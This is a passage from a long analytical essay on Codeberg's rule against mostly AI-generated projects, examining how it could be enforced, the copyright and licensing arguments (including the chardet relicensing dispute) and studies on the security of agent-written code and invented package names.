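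There is a decent case for leaving "mostly" vague. If the limit were fixed at 50%, people could stop at 49% or pad a repository with copied libraries, and moderators would have to measure how much of each project was AI-generated. With a looser word, they can consider the whole project and leave a respected old one alone. Codeberg already applies its 100 MB rule for private repositories this way. It admits that the rule "is not the most precise", judges most cases individually, and may let a heavy contributor go slightly over.

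Some users also want the rule mainly as a signal. In *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a discussion on a forum for Zig programmers, a member of Codeberg e.V. doubts that the association could enforce the clause anywhere near completely, but values it as notice that Codeberg may remove mostly vibe-coded projects at any time, while responsible use of LLMs remains allowed. Another participant sees it simply as a reason Codeberg can give for removing a troublesome project, and a third expects it to keep most such projects away without any enforcement.

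These are good arguments against a percentage, but they don't justify the present wording. A free software contributor with 20 MB of private notes knows they are within the rules, however borderline cases are decided. The Terms of Use give someone like Ronacher no such assurance, and the signal will tend to drive away people who take rules seriously. Codeberg could keep the flexibility and still write the guidelines' main criteria into the terms. A clause against projects that agents produce with little human involvement and that use disproportionate resources would exclude the agent-built application and allow the invoice script. Applying it would still require judgement, but about things a developer can see in advance. Until the members adopt something like it, the tolerance depends on a blog post that Codeberg can revise without asking them.

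## How the rule is enforced

Most of what Codeberg has published about enforcement is in its announcement. Users "won't see a mass-deletion of content within days", Codeberg wrote. Moderators will work out how to apply the rule from cases like those in the informal guidelines, rather than start by listing every project to remove. Codeberg also won't put much time or money into scanning its content automatically.

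These promises are narrow. Codeberg ruled out only mass deletion "within days" and starting from a full list, so it could still do either later. It could also scan on a small scale, such as by running a script that searches new repositories for the names of coding agents. The promises are credible because Codeberg lacks the staff to break them. Spending ten minutes on each of the site's 300,000 repositories would take 50,000 hours, and the association has two part-time employees.

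### From a report to a removal

Without much scanning, moderators will mostly learn of a project from other users. Codeberg's *Contact* page, as it stood before the vote ended, recommends using the "Report content" buttons on user profiles, comments and issues (public threads about bugs and requests). People who have no account, or who want to explain more, can write to an abuse address and describe how the material breaks the Terms of Use. Codeberg promises to investigate every report but warns that it has too few people to send updates.

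Moderators have to deal with spam as well as AI-written projects. One participant in *Codeberg new LLM policy* guesses that casino adverts and other spam make up 50–75% of the accounts opened each day, and says many of them stay up. If this is even roughly right, moderators already struggle with material that is much easier to judge than the origin of code.

Codeberg generally doesn't act on rumours or on reports that are only about what someone did elsewhere, partly to protect itself from manipulation. If a developer boasts on social media that Claude wrote a whole program, and that program is hosted on Codeberg, moderators could presumably take the boast into account because it concerns a project on the site. An unsupported claim that somebody "obviously" uses agents should not lead to action.

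Forgejo's *Moderation tools* describes how the software handles reports. The user picks a category and adds remarks, and the report appears on a page that only administrators see. If several people report the same repository, the page shows one entry with a counter. An administrator can read all the reports, ignore them, mark them as handled, suspend the owner's account, delete the repository, or delete the account with everything in it. A suspended owner can't sign in but may still be able to reach their code over SSH, an encrypted connection that Git can use.

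Forgejo's list has no button for warning an owner or setting a deadline, so a moderator has to write to the owner to do either. Codeberg has said that affected projects needn't move right away, which suggests that moderators would usually write. Deleting a repository rarely destroys the code, because Git normally keeps a full copy on the developer's computer. The bug reports and discussions are only on the site, so an owner who hasn't exported them could lose them.

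Codeberg lets people complain to the association about moderation in its chat rooms, but it doesn't describe an appeal process for owners of hosted projects. An owner who loses a repository can raise the matter on the public issue tracker or write to the support address, where a few volunteers answer in their spare time and replies take very long. By contrast, GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* describes how users can ask for reinstatement or supply more information after a moderation decision. GitHub has far more money for this, but Codeberg could at least promise that a second person will look at a disputed removal, which would take little work if removals are rare.

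By March 2026, before the AI clause, the terms already allowed Codeberg to suspend any account used for activities that harm the association or its platform, "directly or indirectly", even if the terms didn't list them. *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), a note on a site that annotates terms of service, quotes this provision and treats it as a ban on criticism. That reading is a stretch, but the provision does give moderators wide discretion. The AI clause gives them a more specific reason to cite, which also gives the project's owner something more specific to dispute.

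### What a moderator can look at

The easiest evidence to use is an agent's name in the commit records, as author or co-author. Git can also show which commit last changed each line of the current files. A moderator could use this to calculate the share of lines last changed in commits that name an agent, which is about the best measure of "mostly" available to anyone outside the project. For example, if 6,500 of a program's 10,000 lines last changed in such commits, the share is 65%.

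Even this count can be badly wrong. If an agent reformats a handwritten file, Git attributes every line it changed to the agent's commit. A commit with the agent's signature can also include lines that the developer typed. Missing AI-generated lines is probably a more common error than counting handwritten ones, since users can switch the signature off.

An owner can also remove signatures later by rewriting the project's history. This changes the identifying codes of the rewritten commits and all later ones, so anyone with an older copy could notice. It's simpler to develop the program privately and upload the finished files in a single commit. This looks suspicious to a moderator, but many people who write code by hand also publish only once a program works. Signatures can also be false, because Git doesn't check what a developer writes in a commit message. Someone could name Claude as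 co-author of a handwritten change as a joke.

Instruction files are weaker evidence. Many projects that use agents have a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that explains how to build and test the program. The file shows that somebody expected an agent to work on the project, but not how much of the code an agent wrote. A maintainer might add it only so that outside contributors' agents follow the project's rules. Owners can also hide the file by keeping it on their own computers.

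In extreme cases, the speed at which code appears can be evidence of AI use, because nobody types 40,000 lines of working code in a weekend. But a developer can import that many lines from an older project in one minute, and ordinary tools that predate LLMs also generate code in bulk. Commit dates come from the developer's computer and are easy to change. Codeberg can see when the commits reached its servers, but a patient owner could have an agent write the program in a weekend and upload it in pieces over three months.

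Writing style can also reveal that a project is AI-generated. One participant in the Zig forum discussion had received vibe-coded pull requests and found the worst ones easy to spot because they were full of emoji and boasts about improvements that the changes didn't contain. These signs help identify careless submissions, but a project's owner can remove the emoji by telling the agent not to use any.

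Codeberg runs the servers, so it is in the best position to judge resource use. It also learns about many heavy users in advance, because it asks them to apply in a public repository for extra storage or access to its main CI/CD service. SourceHut found that vibe-coded projects tend to stand out for their resource use, with needlessly complicated automatic builds and very frequent commits. Heavy use is a sensible reason to look at a project more closely, but it can't show who wrote the code. A handwritten compiler that needs testing on ten systems also uses a lot of server time, while an invoice script written by an AI agent uses almost none.

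The owner usually knows more than any moderator can find out. Many developers openly write in the project's description that they built it with Claude, and a moderator can ask the others. But even an honest owner may not be able to give a percentage. Ronacher found this with his own projects, and he would bet that it makes the rule hard to enforce. A dishonest owner can deny using AI. A moderator can be fairly sure that a project is mostly AI-generated if it has agent signatures throughout its history, a single developer and enormous builds. But the moderator can do very little about a tidy, medium-sized program whose owner has turned the signature off.

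### Automatic detectors

A detector judges the code itself, without relying on such traces. It's usually a program trained on code by people and code by LLMs to recognize differences in naming, comments and structure. It gives each new piece of code a score, and whoever runs it chooses the score above which code counts as AI-written. Lowering that threshold catches more AI code but also wrongly flags more code written by people.

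The detector's accuracy depends on how closely new code resembles its training data. A new model may write differently from the models in that data, and a developer can ask an agent to copy the style of existing files. Formatting tools also remove many differences in layout between human and AI-generated code. Editing causes a more basic problem, because a function that an agent drafted and a person half rewrote has no single correct label.

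Even a good detector would produce many false alarms on a site of Codeberg's size. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of mostly AI-written projects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table applies these rates to 300,000 repositories, using different shares of AI-written projects. The rates and shares are all invented.

| Share of projects that are mostly AI-written | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
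|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,400 | 14,700 | 73% |
| 10% | 27,000 | 13,500 | 33% |
| 30% | 81,000 | 10,500 | 11% |

The same detector is wrong about roughly three of every four projects it flags if AI-written projects are rare, and one of nine if they are common. Codeberg doesn't know how common they are. In the middle row, moderators would have 40,500 flagged projects to check. At ten minutes each, this would take 6,750 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

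Banning only projects that are "mostly" AI-generated gives handwritten projects a little protection from detector errors. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of files at random, a handwritten project with 200 files will have about ten flagged, far fewer than half. But these errors aren't random. Some people write very regular code throughout a project, with a comment above every function, and a detector that mistakes one of their files for an agent's work may well misjudge most of the others too. Codeberg was right not to rely on scanning, and if it ever does use a detector, a high score should only be a reason for a person to review the project.

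### Hiding AI use and accusing the innocent

Critics worry that the rule will lead people to hide their use of AI. Moderators can use an agent's signature as evidence for removing a project, so a developer who switches it off is probably safer. Users and contributors then lose a record of which parts an agent wrote, which some of them may want to check more carefully. In its announcement, Codeberg complains that some users already instruct their LLMs to hide their traces, and that readers have become more suspicious as a result.

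The announcement also mentions people who put real effort into a bug report or suggestion and were then accused of using an LLM. This mistrust predates the clause, but accusers now have somewhere to send a complaint, and it can lead to a penalty. An accused developer can point to a long history of small commits, old drafts or discussions with other contributors. A newcomer who uploads a first finished program has no such evidence, and even where it exists, an accuser can reply that an agent could have produced it.

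A commenter called defnull gives the best answer to this worry in the discussion of the cryptocurrency proposal that traeai reproduces. Defnull argues that large commercial platforms find it easier and safer to act on complaints than to investigate them, so vague rules are dangerous there and users have to prove their innocence. Nobody has a right to make Codeberg remove an AI project, however, so its moderators can dismiss a doubtful report without disproving it. Banning a project also takes more work than leaving it alone, and defnull expects moderators to deal only with the worst and most obvious offenders. The presidium later referred readers to this comment for the meaning of the cryptocurrency rule. It didn't do so for the AI clause, but the argument about workload applies to both.

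This prediction is mostly convincing. Overworked volunteers have good reason to leave borderline projects alone, and the guidelines already protect most small or established ones. A false accuser would have to target a fairly large, new project without a community. But the argument depends on the moderators' restraint. Codeberg hasn't published a standard of proof, and if a moderator misjudges a project, its owner has no formal way to have someone else review the decision.

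Supporters who value the rule mainly as a signal also argue that it doesn't matter much that someone determined to lie can stay on Codeberg. Most people with an agent-built application have little to gain from hiding how they made it, because GitHub will host the same project for free without any secrecy. One participant in the Zig forum discussion even expects the rule to change almost nothing, since people who choose Codeberg tend to dislike AI tools already.

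The reply works for people who have no particular attachment to Codeberg, but less well for a developer who left GitHub on principle, uses agents carefully and wants to stay. That developer has a real reason to hide their use of agents, because admitting it risks removal. SourceHut also does without detection tools and relies on its users' honesty, but it reserves suspension for people who mislead it. Codeberg could reduce the incentive to hide by promising not to remove a project solely because it carries an agent's signature, and to give owners who answer truthfully time to move.

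### The comparison with IzzyOnDroid

In *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, a discussion on a privacy forum, one commenter calls such policies almost impossible to enforce and cites IzzyOnDroid, a repository of free Android apps, as a warning. The commenter says its AI policy has slowed the admission of new apps "to a crawl" because people can easily hide their use of LLMs. This may be true, but the commenter gives no waiting times, figures from before the policy or link, so the comment alone isn't enough to accept the claim.

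IzzyOnDroid opposes apps that AI tools created "fully or in part" and will most likely reject them, according to its *App Inclusion Policy*. The policy doesn't state how long admission takes. A backlog could have several causes, because reviewers also have to check an app's licence, trackers, signature, description and size, and the project runs on private resources without funding.

IzzyOnDroid decides on each app before publishing it, so every extra question about AI delays somebody. Codeberg lets users upload first and looks at a project only if something draws its attention, so a slowdown at IzzyOnDroid wouldn't be much evidence about Codeberg. Codeberg's moderators can fall months behind without delaying new repositories, although the owners of reported projects may then wait a long time for a decision.

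IzzyOnDroid's procedure for removing apps is more useful to Codeberg than the rumour about how IzzyOnDroid admits them. When an update breaks the rules, IzzyOnDroid usually holds it back, pauses further updates and asks the developers to fix the problem. Updates resume once the problem is fixed, but if that doesn't happen in reasonable time, IzzyOnDroid stops updates for good or removes the app. Codeberg could easily copy the notice and the waiting period. Its developers would find the problem harder to fix, since removing a tracker can take an afternoon, while satisfying the AI clause might mean rewriting half a program.

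### Since the vote

As of 24 October 2026, three months after the vote, Codeberg had posted nothing on its blog since the announcement by Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues, so it had not published revised guidelines, decisions on real projects or a count of removals there. The association had promised to work out the rule case by case, and developers unsure about their own projects would learn a lot from even three or four anonymised examples.

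The number of warnings, removals and appeals since July is unknown. Little public sign of enforcement in the autumn would fit Codeberg's promise not to purge the site, but moderators could also have removed a few dozen projects without outsiders noticing. Codeberg doesn't normally update the people who report a project, and an owner who gets a private warning may prefer to move the project quietly.

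## The copyright and licensing argument

Codeberg hasn't published the legal reasoning behind the clause's point about copyright, but the argument presumably runs like this:

1. Anyone who shares a project on Codeberg has to put it under a free licence.
2. A licence is a permission, and only the copyright owner, or someone the owner has authorised, can give it.
3. With AI-written code, it's uncertain who the owner is, or whether there is one.
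4. So a person who shares a mostly AI-written project can't be sure that its licence is valid.

The third step contains two nearly opposite worries. The code may have no owner, leaving nothing to license, or it may include passages that belong to someone else, which the developer has no right to license. Many opponents of AI also believe that the companies broke the law when they trained their models, but that could be true even if all the generated code were safe to share.

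### Whether anyone owns the code

The fullest official answer in the United States comes from the Copyright Office. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the Office concluded that copyright protects only what a human has expressed. It didn't think that prompts alone, with the tools then available, gave users enough control over the output to count as its authors. People who use AI still own what they write themselves, as long as it remains recognisable in the output, and they can gain rights by creatively arranging or changing AI-generated material. The Office decides such cases individually.

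When the student with the photo sorter asks an agent to add support for video files, the request is an idea, which copyright doesn't protect. The model chooses the functions, their order and nearly everything else about how the code expresses that idea. Under the Office's approach, requesting, reading and approving the new lines doesn't make the student their owner. If the student then reorganises the code and rewrites half of it, they can own those changes.

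The report doesn't bind the courts, but it matters in practice because the owner of an American work normally has to apply for registration before suing for infringement. A federal appeals court agreed with the report's basic point in March 2025, holding in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author. The judges didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute, because the applicant had named a machine as the sole author of a picture.

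German and EU law probably lead to much the same result. The EU's software directive, which Germany has copied into its copyright act, protects a program if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", and under German law the author must be a human being. Code that reflects a developer's own creative choices could meet this test, but code that the developer merely asked an agent to write would not. The EU's highest court hasn't yet ruled on the point. The first generative AI case to reach it, *Like Company v Google*, is still pending and concerns the use of news articles.

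AI companies often promise users whatever rights the company has in the output. This keeps the company from claiming a user's program, but a contract can't create a copyright if the law recognises no author. In *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, a message to a Debian mailing list, Christian (2026) wrote that AI output currently doesn't seem to be copyrightable, except where it reproduces existing works. That's about right for a script from a single prompt, but too sweeping for a program that someone has spent months reshaping.

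### Copies of other people's code

An LLM usually produces new combinations of what it learned in training, but it sometimes repeats a passage nearly word for word. If that passage comes from a copyleft program, whose licence requires changed versions to stay under the same licence, a developer who publishes it under other terms infringes its copyright, even if the developer had never seen the original.

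The best-known American case on this is *Doe v. GitHub*. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot had learned from their public code and could reproduce it without their names and licence terms. Their complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" copies. They relied on a law against removing or altering copyright information, such as an author's name, but a federal appeals court rejected that claim on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026) explained for the court that Copilot creates a new work that never had the name, rather than removing the name from an existing copy.

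Mullin (2026) celebrated the decision as a big win for programmers in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported this outcome in court. The win is narrower than that suggests. The programmers who sued hadn't brought an ordinary claim for copyright infringement, so the court never decided whether Copilot's near-verbatim output infringes. It also declined to consider their argument about removing copyright information from the training data, because they had forfeited it. Two claims for breach of contract, which weren't part of the appeal, are still in the complaint.

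In the leading German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. In November 2025 Munich's regional court, LG München I (2025), ordered OpenAI to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to slides on the ruling by the law professor Förster (2026), a company may copy texts to prepare them for analysis. But if the model memorises the lyrics so that it can reproduce them, the model itself contains a copy, which the legal exception for analysing data doesn't cover. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. That responsibility can shift to a user who deliberately provokes a copy, but not to one who enters a simple prompt.

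The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory cautions that the judgment concerns only those nine lyrics. Even if the judgment stands, it wouldn't protect a developer who uploads a memorised function to Codeberg, because the upload is a new act of copying.

Code is also much less exposed to this problem than lyrics, because there are often only a few sensible ways to do a task such as sorting a list, and copyright doesn't cover a solution that follows from the task. In *Is it free software?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, kleptog (2026) argues that using one of the Linux kernel's algorithms in another product isn't infringement. kleptog expects LLMs to reproduce mostly functional structure, not the literal text. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in *SAS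 Institute v World Programming* (2012) that copyright doesn't protect what a program does. A typical AI-written program will therefore contain little that someone else could claim, though it could include an occasional long, distinctive passage that the developer may not know is there.

### Whether the training was legal

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data for patterns. It applies to computer programs as well as prose. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher accuses Google of using its news articles to train Gemini and answer users' questions. Szpunar (2026), one of the advocates general who propose solutions to the Court of Justice before its judges decide, gave his opinion on 3 November. In his view, training involves copying protected works, but the exception generally permits it.

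*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the limits of this permission for software developers. A company may not take its material from obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers. It must also respect an owner's objection, which for online material has to be machine-readable. The usual method is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists what crawlers may fetch. A free software author who objects to training thus has a legal way to refuse it, but may have trouble finding out whether a company complied.

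Szpunar calls some of his views on training provisional. He also thinks the Court should decline to answer the training questions, since nothing shows that Google trained on this publisher's articles. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his opinion isn't binding and the judges have only begun to deliberate. The judges often follow such opinions, and if they follow this one completely, the training questions will stay open.

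The Munich regional court ruled the other way on 31 July 2026. LG München I (2026) ordered the music company Suno to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth to train its model without GEMA's consent, and the order expressly covers copying in the United States. That judgment isn't final either, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

American courts ask whether training is fair use, which is copying that the law allows without the owner's consent. A federal judge in California held that Meta's training on books was fair. Thirteen authors then asked for permission to appeal, citing differing rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Another appeals court has ruled against a legal research startup that used material from its competitor Westlaw, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes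 that the judges stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI. In May 2025, the Copyright Office predicted in an advance version of the third part of its report that some training would be fair use and some wouldn't.

All of this matters a great deal to the AI companies and the people whose work they used, but it hardly affects the licence on the student's photo sorter. If a company trained its model illegally, the owners of the training material have a claim against the company. The student infringes only by copying somebody's protected code, and an original function isn't a copy, whatever the model was trained on. Members may reasonably refuse to support an industry that they believe exploits free software, as SourceHut did a month later when it objected that AI companies ignore licences and charge people to use the results. But that objection is ethical, and it applies to a single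 AI-written function as much as to a whole program.

### Why copyleft needs an owner

Suppose a company improves a program licensed under the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, and sells the result without publishing its changes. The copyright owner can sue, because the company may copy the program only on the licence's conditions and has broken them. If nobody owns the copyright, the company needs no permission to copy the program, and nobody can enforce the licence even though it is still in the repository.

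A permissive licence such as MIT loses much less, because it already lets a company keep its changes secret and requires little more than that copies include the copyright notice and warranty disclaimer. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), an LWN article, set off a long discussion about this among readers. One reader described the MIT licence as "already very close to no copyright at all" and thought that developers who use it would hardly care if part of their code turned out to be in the public domain.

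LLMs could undermine what copyleft has achieved. OpenWrt, a free operating system for home routers, grew out of code that a manufacturer had to publish because its router ran on Linux, which is under the GPL. In the discussion that kleptog joined, another developer, farnz, argued that OpenWrt would never have existed if the manufacturer could have had an LLM generate a whole router system instead. Even if such a system infringed copyright, proving it would be expensive, because an LLM changes names and details as it copies. Farnz expects this to hurt small copyright holders more than big ones, and most free software authors are very small copyright holders.

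### The chardet rewrite

In its announcement, Codeberg complains of "license laundering", in which an LLM generates copyleft code "out of the training data" and the duty to share alike disappears. The most prominent dispute of this kind was over chardet, a widely used Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence. The LGPL lets closed programs use a library but requires anyone who distributes a changed version of it to share the changes. Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012, as Willison recounts.

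Blanchard had long wanted chardet in Python's standard library, the set of modules that comes with the language, but the LGPL was an obstacle. In 2021 he wrote that he would change the licence if he could. On 2 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite under the MIT licence with the same name and interface for other programs. Claude Code had written it in about five days, according to *License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026).

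Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and opened an issue titled "No right to relicense this project". He argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that the maintainers' claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they knew the old code so well. "Adding a fancy code generator into the mix", he wrote, gave them no additional rights. The usual precaution is a clean room, in which one team writes a specification from the original and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes the new program. Blanchard, however, had worked on chardet for more than a decade.

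Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means to an end, and that he had achieved the end. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He wrote none of the code by hand, but reviewed and tested all of it. Ronacher, who wanted chardet relicensed himself and admits his bias, says Blanchard pointed the model only at the interface and the test suite. A plagiarism detector found less than 1.3% similarity to any earlier release. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* gives the average as 0.04%.

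This defence has some weaknesses. Corbet reports Willison's finding that Claude did read the LGPL source at one point, and adds that its training data surely included every old version. He also doubts that similarity scores can settle whether the new code derives from the old. If an LLM translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the score would be low, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original.

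Lawyers and licensing experts have nevertheless tended to side with Blanchard. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to stay under that licence. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that he is probably right, and considers this one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen. Their argument is stronger than Pilgrim's. Familiarity with the old code makes copying more likely, but it isn't itself infringement, and somebody still has to identify what Blanchard or Claude copied.

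Besides changing the licence, the rewrite raised accuracy on the project's own tests from 88.2% to 98.1% and the number of supported encodings from 84 to 99, according to a reader of Corbet's article who cited the release notes. Many people were annoyed that Blanchard published an allegedly independent program as the next version of the old one. Corbet thinks a new module called "detectchar" would have drawn far less criticism, and he expected the licence change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers.

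Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't require a copyright notice, to avoid the question of whether AI-written code has a copyright. As Meeker points out, this has nothing to do with Pilgrim's complaint. If the new version contained protected LGPL code, Blanchard couldn't release that code under 0BSD either.

"Laundering" is therefore a misleading word for some of what worries Codeberg. If a model reproduces a copyleft function from its training data, the original licence still applies, and the developer is unknowingly breaching it. But a different program that does the same job doesn't breach the licence, even if a model wrote it. People could always write such programs by hand, but it used to take months, and that effort protected copyleft programs about as well as the law did. Meeker expects few serious imitators, because maintaining a separate version usually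 costs more than complying with a licence. I give that argument less weight now that an agent can do the first rewrite in a week and much of the maintenance.

Codeberg's rule would do little about a case like this. Chardet 7.0.0 is almost entirely AI-written, so the clause would exclude it if Blanchard moved it to Codeberg. But the project has twenty years of history and many users, so the informal guidelines would probably allow it.

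### How much of the rule this justifies

Codeberg's terms largely address the concern that nobody owns AI-written code. They already allow public domain material, which anyone may use, study, change and share without a licence. An ownerless program with its source code available gives the public more freedom than the GPL does. If ownership is uncertain, the developer can grant everyone whatever rights the developer may have, so users are safe whether the developer owns all of the code, some of it or none. The remaining risk is that a project advertises copyleft protection that doesn't exist and people contribute because of it.

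Human work can also give a mostly AI-written program an owner. If an agent writes 10,000 lines and a developer plans the structure and rewrites 2,000 of them, the developer probably owns the rewritten lines and perhaps the arrangement of the whole. A copyleft licence could then apply to those parts. The clause still prohibits the program because 80% of its lines are AI-written.

The concern about hidden copies fits the rule even less well, because the risk depends on the amount of AI-written code, not its share of the project. The rule allows the hypothetical project with 80,000 handwritten lines and 30,000 from an agent but bans the invoice script with 2,000 lines from an agent. The larger project has fifteen times as much AI-written code that could contain a copied function, and one such function is enough to infringe. People also paste in code they shouldn't, and hosts normally deal with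 that when the owner complains.

Codeberg's best reply is that the share of AI-written code determines how much of a project the licence still protects if that code turns out to be ownerless or copied. If 30% of a copyleft program is AI-written, the maintainers can replace that part and still own the other 70%, which a company would have to rewrite to ignore the licence. If people wrote only 500 of 10,000 lines, the company could quickly replace those and keep the rest. On this view, "mostly" roughly marks the point at which the licence stops protecting the project as a whole. A complaint about a handwritten function would also be easier to settle, because its author can usually explain where it came from. The owner of an agent-built program often can't, and Codeberg's volunteers couldn't find out either.

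I think this is a good argument for being careful with copyleft projects, and it explains the threshold better than anything in the announcement. But it gives Codeberg hardly any reason to exclude a small tool under MIT or 0BSD, whose author never meant to stop companies from keeping their changes private. The announcement mentions no copyright disputes over AI-written projects on the site. Codeberg could meet most of the concern by asking developers to state which parts an agent wrote, so that contributors would know how much of the code a copyleft licence is likely to protect.

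## The security argument

The clause's other reason for the ban is that mostly AI-written projects have "little safeguards" against harmful code. Borisov paraphrases this as a complaint about the AI tools, but the clause is about the projects. The complaint about projects is stronger, because a tool that refuses to write malware can still make ordinary mistakes that its user never notices. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues make no argument about harmful code in the announcement, so the members' reasoning needs outside evidence to support it.

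### What counts as harmful code

The clause refers to an older point in the same list about harmful code, which also applied to handwritten projects. "Harmful" could mean several things. The student's photo sorter would be malware if it secretly sent people's pictures to a stranger. It could also have an accidental vulnerability, such as a mistake in opening archives that lets a specially made file overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Or the student's own code could be fine but depend on a package, a ready-made component from a public registry, that an attacker controls.

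Codeberg's known problem is malware. In 2025, Codeberg's *We stay strong against hate and hatred* described a "week to week" fight against malware, spam and phishing. In 2024, someone had hidden a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Codeberg responded by seeking volunteers for a malware hunting team, and admitted that people abuse its site to spread malware. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* ban using the site to deliver malicious programs in an attack, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

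A host can't ban accidental vulnerabilities the way it can ban malware, because nearly every sizable program has some. If the older rule is about malware, people who spread it with an agent's help were already breaking the rules, and the new clause adds little. The security argument therefore depends mostly on accidental flaws and bad packages.

### How secure agents' code is

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 150 real vulnerabilities. Most came from public reports, and security experts modelled the other 35 on flaws in their companies' code. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the affected code and had the agents write it again, once as a function, once as a whole file and once as a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. The agents had no internet access and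 got one attempt. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and replayed the original attack against it.

Five of the six models produced working code in about 90% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. Newer models have since surpassed Claude Fable 5 and the runner-up, GPT-5.6-Sol.

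One of the failures shows why a user wouldn't notice a security flaw. Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of settings files. It wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The service passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a standard function that also runs instructions an attacker can put in them. Claude and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of that function.

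The agents did best on memory errors, which they avoided in about a third of attempts, because the necessary checks are part of writing such code well. They almost never prevented a program from revealing private data (0.7%), and nothing in the code indicates which data should be private.

Wu and colleagues tested only places where somebody had already made a serious mistake, and for the public cases they preferred the hardest ones, so these results don't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable. By design, the original code failed every security test too. In some failures, Claude and GPT-5.6-Sol had reproduced the original program from memory, including its flaw. No human developers took the test, so the benchmark can't show whether they would have done better.

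An earlier benchmark had a similar result. It has 186 tasks in existing Python projects, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that over 70% of the agents' working code had exploitable vulnerabilities. Newer models have surpassed those agents too, but roughly the same share of Claude Fable 5's working code was vulnerable ten months later, on a different set of tasks, so better models hadn't obviously solved the problem.

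The missing human comparison is a common weakness in this research, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) makes that comparison and offers the most direct support for Codeberg's claim. It found that AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive than human code but had more high-severity vulnerabilities. That study, too, used models that newer ones have surpassed, and it compared code from AI assistants, not whole projects that an agent had built and tested.

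Studies of published code have found much lower vulnerability rates than the benchmarks. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub repositories for files attributed to tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of the AI-generated code. Python had the highest vulnerability rates, at 16% to 18.5% depending on the tool, compared with 2.5% to about 7% for TypeScript. The overall rates are lower partly because most files don't do anything security-sensitive. A search for known patterns also misses flaws that only appear when someone attacks the running program.

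*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample. Whether this means AI-written code was safer depends on how much of the code people wrote. If they wrote 90% of it and introduced 75% of the vulnerabilities, AI-written code had three times as many vulnerabilities per line as human-written code. If they wrote 60%, it had half as many.

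All this gives Codeberg's members good reason to distrust agent-written code that nobody has checked. The evidence that such code is worse than human-written code is weaker, and is based on models that are no longer the best.

### Packages that don't exist

LLMs sometimes recommend plausible-sounding packages that nobody has published. In an attack called "slopsquatting", attackers can ask popular models many programming questions, collect the invented names, and upload malware under those names to PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. When a developer later asks a model a similar question and gets the same name, their computer installs and runs the attacker's package.

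In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often this could happen. He put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, which newer models have since surpassed. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist at the time. In a comparable study of 2024 models, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's test, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models have caught up with the commercial ones, which have barely improved.

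Small models that run on a developer's own computer may still do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) checked 823 package suggestions from such models, and its classifier flagged 179 as invented. Only half of those names, about 11% of all suggestions, were missing from PyPI. The others existed but looked suspicious, often because the model had used a short or outdated name for a real package. Churilov made a similar correction. His earlier versions had counted some valid code as invented packages, and his rates fell by about a fifth when he checked every name against the live registries.

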